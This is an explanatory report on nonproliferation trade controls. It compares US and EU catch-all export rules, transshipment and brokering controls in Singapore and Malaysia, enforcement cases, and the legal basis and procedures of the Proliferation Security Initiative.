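| Government informs the exporter | BIS may require a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of nuclear use or diversion | The national authority says that the items "are or may be intended" for a weapons use |
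| Exporter knows | The exporter needs a licence, and knowledge includes "reason to know" | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| Exporter suspects | No separate trigger | Each member state may add one |
| Nuclear uses covered | Nuclear explosives, and fuel-cycle work such as isotope separation, including work under IAEA inspection | Nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices |

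The last row matters because a government that wants weapons-grade uranium can present its enrichment plant as a source of reactor fuel. An American seller that knows its unlisted pipework will go into such a plant generally has to apply for a licence, whatever the buyer says the plant is for. A European seller could argue that it knew only of a civilian project, at least until its government told it otherwise.

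American law puts the burden of judgement on the exporter, because "reason to know" covers much of what Europeans would call suspicion. BIS states that the term goes beyond "positive knowledge". The EU leaves more to officials, and its rule varies because the suspicion trigger is optional. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2025) lists the states that have reported applying it. In Belgium, the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that the trigger applies in Flanders, under a decree of December 2025, and in Wallonia, under a decree of 2014. A company in Antwerp must apply for a licence if it has grounds for suspicion, while a competitor in a country without the trigger can ship the same goods until it becomes aware of the weapons use or receives a notice.

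The American rules also extend further abroad, covering re-exports of American goods from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. A separate provision forbids Americans from knowingly supporting weapons programmes, even if the goods involved have no connection with the United States.

### Where catch-all rules came from

Catch-all rules are about two decades older than Resolution 1540. Nilsson traces the American rules to the early 1980s, when the government began to control unlisted items meant for nuclear uses. Officials had realised in the 1970s that common goods could help other countries make weapons. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had used simple dual-use items for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The United States then extended the approach under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative.

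The end of the Cold War gave Washington another reason for a catch-all rule. It was removing many goods from its control lists, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By 2000, according to Nilsson, more than 95 per cent of American exports were items not on the main control list. A catch-all rule let the government keep some control over this trade without licensing all of it.

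*EU Dual-Use Reform*, a position paper by the Federation of German Industries (BDI), says instead that catch-all controls originated in Germany in the 1990s. That may be true of the European version, but the American nuclear rule came earlier. The EU adopted a common catch-all in 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines at its meeting in Göteborg in May 2004, a month after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540.

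A catch-all rule might not have stopped Khan. Spain and Italy were already subject to the EU rule when equipment for Libya's machine shop left or passed through them. The Malaysian police concluded that the governments concerned, and some of the companies, did not know what the equipment was really for. If they were right, none of the rule's triggers would have applied.

Supporters defend the rules on more modest grounds. Poitevin (2009), in *The «catch-all clause», an instrument to fight proliferation*, accepts that they have made more work for governments and companies, but argues that they have mainly let officials adjust controls to fast-changing technology and risky customers, which is hard to do with a list. BDI objected when the European Commission and Parliament proposed a catch-all for surveillance technology that might threaten human rights. It had an interest in the outcome, since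 its members would have had to carry out the checks, but it is far harder for an exporter to judge a foreign customer's intentions than the strength of an alloy.

### Whether Resolution 1540 requires a catch-all

Resolution 1540 never uses the term "catch-all". Any duty to adopt catch-all controls has to come from paragraph 3(d), which requires "appropriate effective" export controls and end-user controls. The argument for such a duty is that a system cannot be effective if the Khan network could have avoided it by buying unlisted goods. End-user checks would also achieve little if officials had no power to act on what they found.

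The wording also allows a narrower reading. Paragraph 3(d) covers only "related materials", a term defined to exclude unlisted goods, so a state could check end users only for listed items. The drafters left out a catch-all rule, which supports this reading.

In practice, many officials treat catch-all controls as part of implementing the resolution. The *Report of Kazakhstan on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2019) lists "catch-all controls" among the main provisions of the country's export law. The 1540 Committee's matrix, a table of each state's measures, also has an entry for them. But the Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* restates paragraph 3(d) without mentioning catch-all controls, and says the Committee does not require any particular control list. The WTO likewise notes that the resolution prescribes no specific trade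 measures.

In September 2025 the Committee adopted its first technical reference guide. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes it as a voluntary guide to national export controls. Because the guide is voluntary, it can encourage states to adopt catch-all rules but cannot determine what paragraph 3(d) requires of them.

### Designs, software and advice

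Resolution 1540 includes technology in its definition of related materials, but it does not mention email or other electronic transfers. National laws have added the specific rules for these. Intangible technology transfer means sending controlled knowledge, designs or software electronically or by word of mouth instead of in a physical shipment. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but an email crosses the border without a customs declaration, and the sender still has the original.

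The Khan network sent technology electronically as well as by ship. SCOPE's 15 drawings of faulty tubes went to Singapore by fax. They were probably harmless, but a rotor drawing could have been sent the same way. Tinner's work at SCOPE also transferred skills, and the network trained its customers. Tahir alleged that Peter Griffin, a British businessman, twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to attend courses in Spain on operating a lathe.

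EU law covers most of these channels. Its definition of an export includes sending software or technology out of the Union by email, fax or telephone, and "making available" a file in electronic form to someone outside. A company can therefore export a design by giving an engineer abroad access to a server. Reading a controlled design aloud over the telephone also counts. A separate article on technical assistance covers training and consultancy for weapons programmes, under conditions similar to those of the catch-all.

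American law can treat a disclosure as an export even if nothing leaves the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled source code to a foreign employee, this is a "deemed export" to the employee's country. A foreign national can also receive controlled technology by inspecting equipment or in conversation. ICPA (2009), an association of trade compliance staff, complained that firms might need licences to share technology with their own employees and subsidiaries, and that the delays held up product development.

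Cloud storage made it harder to decide when an export takes place, because a company may not know which country its files are in. In effect, American law controls the ability to read a file more than the file's location. Since 2016 it has exempted unclassified technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, as long as the encryption meets a specified standard and the owner does not deliberately store the data in certain countries. The sender may still need a licence to share the password or decryption key if they know it will give the recipient access to controlled technology.

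Both systems exempt information that is already public. This protects ordinary science and publishing, but it also means export law can do little once someone has put a design online. The same limit applies to AI model weights that a developer has published.

### How governments enforce the rules

Companies and universities do much of the work of controlling electronic transfers, because they hold the files. Under a typical compliance programme, they identify which designs and software need a licence, limit who can open them and keep access records that regulators can inspect. The EU requires exporters to keep their records for at least five years, and it gives multinational groups with a compliance programme a general licence for some internal transfers of software and technology.

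Freight companies add a check on physical goods. According to UNODA, DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens all shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, American and European sanctions lists. No carrier screens an email attachment sent between two laboratories. Universities are a particular worry because researchers routinely share unpublished work with foreign colleagues. Germany started the Erlangen Initiative in 2023 to help universities with export controls, according to a paper on the United Nations website. It followed the model of an earlier programme for industry.

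These arrangements work best with people who want to obey the law. Investigators have to deal with deliberate offenders, and the United States has prosecuted several. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software, would plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and pay more than 140 million dollars in penalties. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology. In February 2015 the Commerce Department had used its power to inform exporters to publicly restrict sales to the university, because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear explosive activities. From then on, Cadence had no excuse for not knowing about the restriction.

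Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under an alias. University staff downloaded software and chip-design technology from the company's portals. In May 2015 a sales manager told colleagues to use the alias in English because the subject was "too sensitive". Such emails helped prosecutors show what employees had known, but the guilty plea came ten years after the restriction. By then the university had had the software for years, and no penalty could undo what its engineers had learned from it.

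In an older case, John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was working on a US Air Force project to improve the wings of drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data and took some of the material to China in 2006, although the university's export control officer had warned him about the rules. In 2009, a court sentenced him to four years in prison under the law on arms exports. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), an appeals court upheld the conviction and held that prosecutors had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the data was on the munitions list.

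Cadence and Roth both left evidence in organisations that kept records. But Tinner took SCOPE's hard disk, and a careful smuggler today could use a personal account or an encrypted channel. Investigators may also discover a transfer too late to bring a case. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 63* (2026) reports that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in April 2026 to extend the time limit for civil and criminal export cases from the usual five years to ten. The extension would help authorities punish transfers discovered late, but it would not make transfers easier to detect.

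## Controls on transit, transshipment, brokering and finance

Export licences apply where a shipment starts. A large share of container cargo then passes through a third country's port, where officials have another chance to stop it. Paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 covers this transit and transshipment.

### How cargo crosses a hub

A container in transit through a hub port stays on the ship that brought it. In transshipment, dockworkers unload the container and later load it onto another ship, sometimes after days on the quay or in a warehouse. Because nobody in the country has bought the goods, the law usually doesn't treat them as imports. Singapore charges no duty or sales tax on transshipped goods, according to Singapore Customs' *Transhipment Procedures Overview*. With no tax to collect, customs officers have less reason to open the container.

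Under Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online), goods count as transshipped only if they travel on a through bill of lading, a transport contract for the whole journey, and have no consignee (recipient) in Singapore. An officer who reads the bill learns at least the declared destination.

The Khan network hid even that by splitting the journey, and SCOPE's papers named a Dubai trading company as the buyer. Under a definition like Singapore's, this would be an import followed by an export, so a law that covered only transshipment would not apply.

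Free zones make such splitting easier. Traders can store and repackage goods there without full import formalities, so the hub may have no clear record linking incoming and outgoing goods. A front company can also hide the end user. *Middleman Arrested for Allegedly Directing Malaysia-Based Iranian Illicit Procurement Scheme* (Albright, Brannan and Stricker, 2010) describes charges against Majid Kakavand, an Iranian whom French authorities arrested in March 2009. He and two associates allegedly ran Evertop Services, a company in Malaysia that bought electronics for Iran, so a supplier checking the order would have seen a Malaysian customer.

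### Permits, cargo data and risk profiles

A permit rule requires shippers to tell the government about sensitive cargo before it arrives. Singapore Customs asks them to apply at least five working days before loading, or before the vessel arrives if the goods are only in transit (*Scope of Control*, 2026). Smugglers probably won't apply, which lets officers hold their cargo for lacking a permit, and that is much easier to prove than a plan to build a weapon.

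Hubs limit these demands because most of the cargo is harmless. Feroz (2025), in *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, explains that everything on Singapore's control list needs a permit for export, but only goods on two separate schedules always need one for transshipment or transit. Other listed goods can pass without a permit unless they stay in the free trade zone for more than 21 days after arriving by air or 45 days after arriving by sea. Singapore's catch-all rule also applies to cargo that is only passing through.

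Singapore's rule for North Korea is simpler. Since November 2017 it has banned all commercial trade with the country, including cargo passing through Singapore. Officers therefore do not have to judge what the goods are for, but they still have to discover that North Korea is the destination.

Malaysia's law requires a permit for every listed item that passes through the country. Applicants originally had to attach a statement of end use. In 2017 the government relaxed this requirement for transit and transshipment cargo that the applicant does not own (Yusof, 2017, *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall*). These applicants can submit an invoice, packing list or bill of lading instead, unless the shipment involves one of thirteen restricted countries or needs a special permit. The change is reasonable for a shipping agent who has never met the final buyer, but front companies can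 produce invoices as easily as honest firms.

Customs should ideally have a ship's manifest before the ship docks, so that officers can find the container and take it off during scheduled unloading. Dunne (2013) makes this recommendation in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, drawing on his time as head of counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority.

Officers can't read every manifest closely, so they use risk profiles to choose which cargo to examine. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat (2019) lists the factors as the product, its end use, its end user, the shipping route and any re-export. Officers check names against Malaysia's list of restricted buyers and other countries' blacklists. They also check whether an item falls just below the control list's specifications or could substitute for a listed one.

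According to the IAEA, 42 radiation monitors at Port Klang, Malaysia's main port, check all import, export and transshipment cargo. They can detect radioactive material but not aluminium centrifuge parts, which give off no radiation.

### From a flagged shipment to a seizure

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat, which administers the country's export control law, has set out how a case proceeds:

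1. A warning from a foreign government goes to the foreign ministry, which decides which agency should have it. Local tips go to the secretariat.
2. The police Special Branch contacts the shipping line and judges whether the information is reliable. Customs supplies the shipping documents.
3. If the case falls under the law, the secretariat convenes a committee of police, customs, the foreign ministry and a technical agency.
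4. Officers detain the container at the port or airport, inspect the goods and test them.
5. If the committee has no concerns about the product, its use or its user, officers release the container. Otherwise the case becomes a formal police report.
6. The police investigate, and the technical agency writes an assessment. The committee then makes a recommendation to the Attorney General's Chambers, and the case ends in charges or in the container's release.

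In an early case, Malaysian police acted on a tip in March 2011 and took two containers off the MV Bunga Raya Satu, which was sailing from China to Iran. A freight forwarder had declared the cargo as equipment for mixing or storing liquids in the pharmaceutical, chemical or food industry. Fox News' *Malaysia ship with illegal cargo was Iran bound* reported that the police suspected the equipment could help make nuclear weapons. They had grounds to act while they were still investigating because the cargo had no permit. The ship sailed the next day without the containers.

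Time is often the main constraint. Dunne considers transit the harder case, because the ship may leave within hours and officers must unload a container that nobody planned to unload. Many states let officers do this only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the cargo breaches UN sanctions. If the officers are wrong, the government may have to compensate the shipper. Transshipped cargo waits on land, so officers can check the papers or the goods first, and they usually have wider powers. Malaysia bars claims for costs or damages after a seizure, so traders bear the cost of official mistakes.

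### How the hubs changed their laws

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act took effect on 1 January 2003, before the Khan scandal, and already dealt with goods in transit. Parliament revised the act's main provisions in 2007, including the minister's power to list military and dual-use goods. The act's enforcement powers expressly apply inside free trade zones.

Malaysia followed in 2010. According to Lieggi and Sabatini's *Malaysia's Export Control Law*, the government announced the Strategic Trade Act on the eve of an American-hosted nuclear security summit, after numerous trafficking cases had involved the country. The first version, the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, set severe minimum penalties, including ten years in prison or a fine of 10 million ringgit for knowingly moving listed goods without a permit. If the goods were arms and someone died as a result, the penalty was death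 or life imprisonment.

Businesses complained, and Conventus Law (2017) describes the 2017 amendments as meant to keep Malaysia competitive as a trading hub. The amendments turned the old minimum penalties into maximums and let officials settle lesser cases for a fine. By November 2017, according to Yusof, the authorities had issued 16,154 permits and registered 550 companies, which shows that many firms used the system but not whether it prevented illicit trade.

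| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2003 | 1 January 2011 |
| Listed goods passing through | Permit for goods on the transit and transshipment schedules, and for others that overstay in a free zone | Permit for all |
| Unlisted goods with a possible weapons use | Permit for export, transit or transshipment | Notice to the authorities 30 days before export |
| Maximum prison term for a first offence | Two years | Ten years for a deliberate offence in which nobody dies |
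| Maximum fine for a first offence | S$100,000 or three times the goods' value, whichever is greater | 10 million ringgit, or 20 million for a company, for a deliberate offence |
| Settlement out of court | Up to S$10,000 per offence | Up to half the maximum fine |

Malaysia's rule on unlisted goods is loosely drafted. The duty to notify mentions only exports, but the penalties attached to it also mention transit and transshipment. The trade ministry reads the rule as covering all three, and in July 2025 it applied the rule to American AI chips passing through the country (MLex, *Malaysia requires permit for export, transshipment, transit of US-made AI chips*, 2025).

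The Malaysian bill also contained something close to a transit rule for data. It covered offences committed abroad if someone sent controlled technology through a device in Malaysia. But a file in transit has no manifest, and the device's operator would rarely know what was passing through it.

The United Arab Emirates passed its first general law on strategic goods, Federal Law No. 13, in 2007 and replaced it with a broader one in 2021. The 2007 law required permits to export or re-export listed goods, and re-export was the step the Khan network had used in Dubai. Lieggi and Sabatini describe traffickers switching from Dubai to Malaysian ports after a change in Dubai. If tighter Emirati rules were the reason, the law had some effect but moved part of the problem to Malaysia. Few prosecutions under the Emirati law seem to be public, so it is hard to judge how strictly the authorities enforced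 it.

Singapore publishes more about its cases. Singapore Customs' *Enforcement* describes a freight company that was fined for declaring military connectors as ordinary ones, and two people who were jailed for 9 and 18 months for brokering arms to Syria. In a later case, the company Hydronav exported a sonar system worth about S$2 million without a permit, and it ended up with Myanmar's navy. Customs learned of the sonar from a complaint. The Star's *Two Singaporeans admit role in illegal S$2mil sale of sonar* (2023) reported that prosecutors sought a fine of more than S$1 million, equal to the company's profit. These cases all concern conventional military goods, and none was about cargo merely passing through Singapore.

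Some seizures become public only years later. In 2011, officers at Port Klang seized 250 kilograms of military communications equipment made by Glocom, a company that Reuters linked to North Korea. Oman Observer's *Malaysia says intercepted N Korean arms for Thailand* reported the police chief's account of the seizure in 2017, when Malaysia was denying that it had violated UN sanctions. The public record therefore probably understates how many shipments transshipment hubs have stopped, though governments also choose which successes to reveal.

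### Dealers who never touch the goods

A broker can arrange a sale between two foreign countries from an office in a third. The goods never pass through customs in the broker's country, so the law has to regulate the deal itself. According to a presentation by UniSZA, a Malaysian university, a broker under the 2010 act did not need to possess the item or bring it into Malaysia, and freight forwarders and banks also counted as brokers.

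Since 2017 Malaysia has defined brokers more narrowly, as people who negotiate, arrange or carry out sales from one foreign country to another. Anyone who only provides transport, finance, insurance or general advertising is exempt. Singapore's act has a similar exemption. The exemption spares thousands of ordinary firms from registering, but it also covers firms that know what the goods are for. Governments need other laws to reach a shipper or bank that knowingly helps proliferators, because Resolution 1540 requires controls on those services too.

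Tahir's dealings show why the definition of brokering matters. His arrangement with SCOPE would now count as an export from Malaysia, and the exporter would have to get any permit required. Arranging for parts to be made in Turkey for Libya would count as brokering, but Malaysia's brokering rule covers only listed goods, while Singapore's also has a catch-all for unlisted ones. Both countries would still have to find out about such a deal without any record of it in their ports.

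Malaysia may narrow its rule further. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* (2025) describes a government proposal to require only brokers of specific military items to register. Officials could then concentrate on arms, but dual-use dealers like those who supplied Khan would no longer have to register.

### Banks and carriers

A broker who never handles the goods still has to pay for them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tells countries to freeze without delay the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has listed for proliferation. Since 2020 it has also expected governments and financial firms to assess their risk of breaching these sanctions. Banks therefore compare the names of customers and payees with sanctions lists and investigate possible matches.

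This works only if the name is on a list, and networks can set up a new company faster than the Council can list it. In an ordinary transfer, a bank usually sees two names and an amount, and little about the goods. A payment from a Dubai trading company for machined aluminium would probably have raised no alarm. Some of the network's business avoided banks. Tahir told the Malaysian police, in a statement that Iran Watch reproduces, that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran, and that the payment of about 3 million dollars came in cash, in two briefcases.

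The rules also leave out some of the people who set up such companies. The Stimson Center points to lawyers and accountants, whom many countries do not regulate for this purpose and who help North Korea trade in dual-use goods. Legislation has also been slow. In December 2024, two decades after Resolution 1540, Malaysia's Senate passed a bill making it a specific offence to finance weapons-related activity, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Anti-Money Laundering, Anti-Terrorism Financing and Proceeds of Unlawful Activities (Amendment) Bill 2024* (2025).

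Carriers know more about the cargo than banks do. In March 2026 Aaron Dunne, apparently the same former customs official, described DHL's screening to UN officials. UNODA reports that DHL applies one set of policies on export controls, sanctions and customs across more than 220 countries and territories. It combines its mandatory screening with risk assessments and internal audits, and it discusses possible violations with the authorities where national law allows.

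A large carrier can thus apply the same checks in countries with weak laws as in countries with strict ones. It can also compare shipments across borders, which a single customs service usually cannot. But this is DHL's own description, and it omits how many suspect shipments the checks have found. A smuggler whom DHL refuses can look for a less careful carrier. Sanctions screening would also have missed the Dubai firms that received SCOPE's parts unless those firms were already on a sanctions list.

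### Who bears the cost of inspection

Transshipment hubs object that they bear the cost of inspecting goods they neither made nor bought. Shipping lines can move to another port if delays grow, and Malaysia's ministry said it hoped its softer penalties would attract foreign investment. The burden is heavier for poorer states, which may lack trained officers, laboratories and electronic cargo systems. At the Security Council's briefing in March 2026, several members raised the uneven capacities of developing countries. The Stimson Center says states struggle to get help through the 1540 Committee.

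Supporters of these controls usually argue that officers need to open very few containers. Singapore Customs relies on intelligence and risk profiling, audits the documents of past shipments, and examines suspicious cargo at the border and in free trade zones. The Bunga Raya Satu case supports this approach, since the police removed two containers and the ship left a day later.

The reply answers the concern about delay better than the concern about fairness. Targeting depends on good information, which came from outside the customs service in both the Bunga Raya Satu and Hydronav cases. A rich hub with close ties to foreign intelligence agencies will receive more warnings than a small port, and it can afford the staff to act on them. Tracing goods through a hub takes work even with information. In November 2026 Malaysian officials were trying to find out whether chips that had entered or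 crossed the country had left it legally, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026).

Traffickers can also move to places with fewer controls. According to UNODA, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, have export control laws. Stricter checks in Singapore or Port Klang give traffickers a reason to try ports in the other five countries.

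## How the Proliferation Security Initiative stops shipments

Traffickers who avoid strict ports still have to move their cargo by sea or air, where other states may try to stop it. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a freighter, the So San, in the Arabian Sea at the request of the United States, which had tracked the ship since shortly after it left North Korea. The So San flew no flag. The boarding party found sacks of cement covering 15 Scud missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid for the missiles' engines. The manifest listed neither the missiles nor the acid.

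Yemen then protested that it had bought the missiles for its own defence under an old contract. The United States let the ship go two days after the boarding. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said the United States could stop and search the ship but had "no clear authority to seize" the cargo.

Boarding the ship was easier to justify than seizing the missiles, because a warship may board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. No treaty forbade North Korea to sell the missiles or Yemen to buy them. The concept of contraband, which some people suggested as grounds for seizure, applies only in wartime, as Ahlström notes in a 2005 analysis of the PSI's legal basis.

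The law may not have been the only reason for the release. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reports that Fleischer also said Yemen, an ally against terrorism, posed no threat to the United States. Vice President Dick Cheney had spoken to Yemen's president, and Yemen had promised to keep the missiles and buy no more from North Korea. Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair* cites experts who thought that the ship was breaking various laws and that the Americans would almost certainly have confiscated the cargo on a technicality if the buyer had been Iran. Spain's government had expected the undeclared cargo to be reason enough to hold the ship and was baffled by the release.

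### From the So San to the PSI

The release was awkward for the White House, which had published a strategy a day earlier calling interdiction a critical part of American policy. When Bush announced the PSI in Kraków the following May, he said states needed "the means and authority" to seize weapons in transit. He also said the United States and its allies had begun work on new agreements to search ships and planes.

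Eleven countries held the first PSI meeting in Madrid in June 2003. By their second meeting, in Brisbane in July, they were promising to act within existing national and international law. Ahlström sees this as a shift in emphasis from changing the law to finding out what it already allowed. The shift made the PSI easier to join but left much of the So San problem unsolved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), it is unclear whether the So San affair would have ended differently if the PSI had existed.

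### The Statement of Interdiction Principles

The group agreed on its Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris on 4 September 2003. The statement contains four principles (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2018).

Under the first, participants commit to stopping weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems and related materials on their way to and from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". This covers government buyers such as Libya, which Resolution 1540 mostly leaves to treaties. The Statement names no countries, so the participants in an operation decide who is of concern, based on whether a country or group is trying to acquire such weapons or trading in them.

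Under the second principle, participants agree to share information quickly, protect each other's secrets and set aside resources for operations. Under the third, they review their own laws and work to strengthen them, along with international law, where necessary. The fourth lists six specific actions for them to take, as far as national law and international obligations allow.

| Action under the fourth principle | Strength of the commitment |
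|---|---|
| Not to carry suspect cargo, or let anyone under their jurisdiction carry it | Firm, but the Statement does not define "related materials" |
| To board and search their own ships when they reasonably suspect them | Firm, and within powers that states already had |
| To let other states board their ships | They will "seriously consider" it |
| To stop and search suspect ships in their own waters, and set conditions for entering port | "Appropriate actions" only |
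| To make suspect aircraft land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance | Firm, with a choice between the two |
| To inspect suspect cargo at their transshipment points | Firm |

The missing definition matters most for the first action, because a government cannot easily forbid its shipping companies to carry "related materials" without telling them what these are. Ahlström suggests using the export control lists, but points out that they are meant to control trade in the listed goods, most of which is legitimate, not to ban it.

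### What endorsement involves

A state joins the PSI by endorsing the Statement. The National Defense University's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026) describes this as a political commitment. The Statement consistently uses "commitments" rather than "obligations", which Ahlström takes as a sign that the participants did not intend to be legally bound. A state therefore breaks no law by endorsing the Statement and then letting a suspect ship pass.

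The group also asks newcomers to review their legal powers, name a contact for interdiction requests and identify ships or other assets they could contribute. It encourages them to consider boarding agreements and take part in exercises.

Ahlström thinks the founders avoided a treaty mainly because they wanted quick results. Treaty talks often take years, and some governments would have needed their parliaments' approval. The Congressional Research Service adds that American officials wanted to keep the arrangement informal, and that other countries were worried about sovereignty and free passage.

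The PSI has no secretariat or budget of its own. Participating governments supply the staff and ships, and experts from 21 of them meet as the Operational Experts Group to discuss threats and plan exercises. The PSI has run for more than two decades, although early critics doubted that such a loose arrangement could last.

As of June 2026, 116 states had endorsed the Statement. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes several countries that the Khan network used or supplied, among them Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Libya. The list also includes Yemen, but not China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan or South Africa.

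Russia is also missing, although it joined in May 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative* reported that Russia had hesitated because it doubted that stopping cargo in transit was lawful. In October 2022 Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to an experts' meeting in Rome. According to TASS's *Moscow protests Italy's move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting*, the Russian foreign ministry called Russia a full member and dissociated itself from anything agreed at the meeting.

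Much of the PSI's visible work consists of exercises. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that experts from 26 countries took part in Pacific Shield 25 in Tokyo in December 2025. Australian, Japanese, South Korean and American forces practised off the Boso Peninsula, while Japanese customs officers, police and coast guards rehearsed a port operation in Tokyo Bay. New Zealand offered to host the next exercise in the series, Maru 2026. France also held an exercise, Golden Isles, in 2025.

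In June 2026, more than sixty officials from 13 countries met in Oslo. They worked through hypothetical cases, watched a demonstration in a Norwegian port and discussed what to do with dangerous cargo after seizing it. A government that stops a shipment may have to store it, prove what it is and eventually dispose of it, so customs officers and lawyers attend these events alongside naval crews.

### From a tip to a seizure

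An interdiction usually starts with intelligence about a particular cargo. Officials then need to find out who owns the ship, which country's flag it flies and where it will call next. The flag matters because the country that registers a ship, called the flag state, has the main legal authority over it at sea.

Officials then look for the place where the law gives them the most freedom to act. The Congressional Research Service compares this to a "broken tail-light scenario", in which police stop a car for a minor fault because they suspect something worse. Officials can sometimes avoid the legal question by asking the shipping company to divert the ship, as they did with the BBC China.

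**In port.** A foreign merchant ship that enters a port comes under local law, so the port state can search it without asking the flag state. But it can keep the cargo only if the shipment broke local law. In 1999 Indian officials searched the Ku Wol San, a North Korean freighter, and found missile equipment apparently bound for Pakistan. They confiscated it because nobody had declared it. According to Ahlström, they later said they would have let properly declared goods through, since carrying arms to another country was not by itself a reason to seize them. A transit law like Singapore's gives port officials a firmer basis for seizing cargo.

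**In the territorial sea.** A coastal state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coastal baselines. Foreign ships may pass through it without stopping as long as they do not threaten the state's peace or security, a right called innocent passage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists the activities that make passage non-innocent, and carrying weapons to a third country is not among them. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the list was complete and that the right applied whatever a ship's cargo.

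A coastal state generally needs a request for help from the captain or one of the flag state's diplomats or consuls before it can search a ship that is only passing through its waters. It can act without a request if a crime on board affects the country or disturbs its peace, or to stop drug trafficking, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes no such exception for weapons materials. The coastal state has more power over a ship heading for one of its ports, because it can make a search a condition of entry.

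A coastal state may also claim a contiguous zone, out to 24 nautical miles, in which it can enforce its customs laws. This lets it act against a ship that plans to unload in its ports, but gives it no power over cargo that will stay on board. The PSI's Statement nonetheless commits participants to "stop and/or search" suspect ships in both the territorial sea and the contiguous zone. Ahlström finds most of the Statement consistent with international law, but thinks this part could conflict with it. Participants would answer that the Statement limits every action to what international law allows, but it is then unclear how much the commitment adds.

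**On the high seas**, a warship normally needs the flag state's consent to board a foreign merchant ship. The same applies in the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coastal state's baselines. There, the coastal state has rights over fish and other natural resources but not over passing cargo.

The law of the sea allows a warship to board a ship without consent if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or actually has the warship's own nationality. Trafficking in weapons of mass destruction is not one of these grounds. The Statement does not ask participants to stop other countries' ships on the high seas without consent, perhaps because its drafters knew their legal case would be weak.

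Governments have sometimes invoked self-defence instead. France searched foreign ships for arms bound for Algeria in the late 1950s and 1960s, and the flag states objected strongly. Israel made the same argument in January 2002, when it seized the Karine A, a ship in the Red Sea carrying weapons that Israel said were for the Palestinian Authority. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how far this covers attacks that have not happened yet. The self-defence argument would be particularly weak for a shipment of centrifuge parts, which might contribute to a bomb years later.

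A state controls the airspace above its land and territorial sea, and aircraft have no right of innocent passage there. Scheduled airlines need its permission to enter. Other civil flights may cross without permission but must land if the state orders them to. The state can therefore order an inspection without anyone else's consent.

Enforcing an order to land is harder. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, states agreed to amend the main aviation treaty to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If the pilot ignores the order, the authorities may have few safe options. Customs officers make most seizures of dual-use air cargo before the plane leaves.

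Government ships and aircraft are a larger gap, because other states cannot legally search them. The Congressional Research Service cites a Pakistani military transport plane that reportedly collected missiles from North Korea in 2002. No PSI member could have forced it down for a search, but a country on its route could have refused it permission to fly over, since government aircraft need consent to enter foreign airspace.

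### Getting consent from the flag state

Getting consent to board a ship takes time, and the ship can reach a friendly port while diplomats exchange messages. The United States has therefore arranged procedures in advance, and by 2018 it had signed boarding agreements with 11 countries, starting with Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama in 2004. These three have the world's largest ship registries by tonnage. The agreements follow earlier ones against drug smuggling.

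Most of the 11 countries run flags of convenience, registries that foreign shipowners choose for lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter regulation. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 estimate by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that ships under these flags carried out over 70 per cent of reported sea transfers of narcotics, dual-use goods and destabilising military equipment. That share may not be evidence that smugglers prefer these flags, because more than 70 per cent of all merchant ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's. But it does suggest that agreements with a few large registries can cover a lot of traffic.

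The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) sets out the procedure. Suppose an American warship meets a suspect freighter that claims Marshall Islands nationality, outside any country's territorial sea:

1. The Americans send the Marshall Islands' maritime office the ship's name and position and the reason for their suspicion.
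2. The office acknowledges the request immediately and checks whether the ship is on its register.
3. If it is, the Marshall Islands can board the ship itself, let the Americans do so, join them or refuse.
4. If the office does not answer within four hours of acknowledging the request, the Americans may board, inspect the documents, question the crew and search.
5. If they find evidence of proliferation, they ask what they may do with the ship, its cargo and the people on board.

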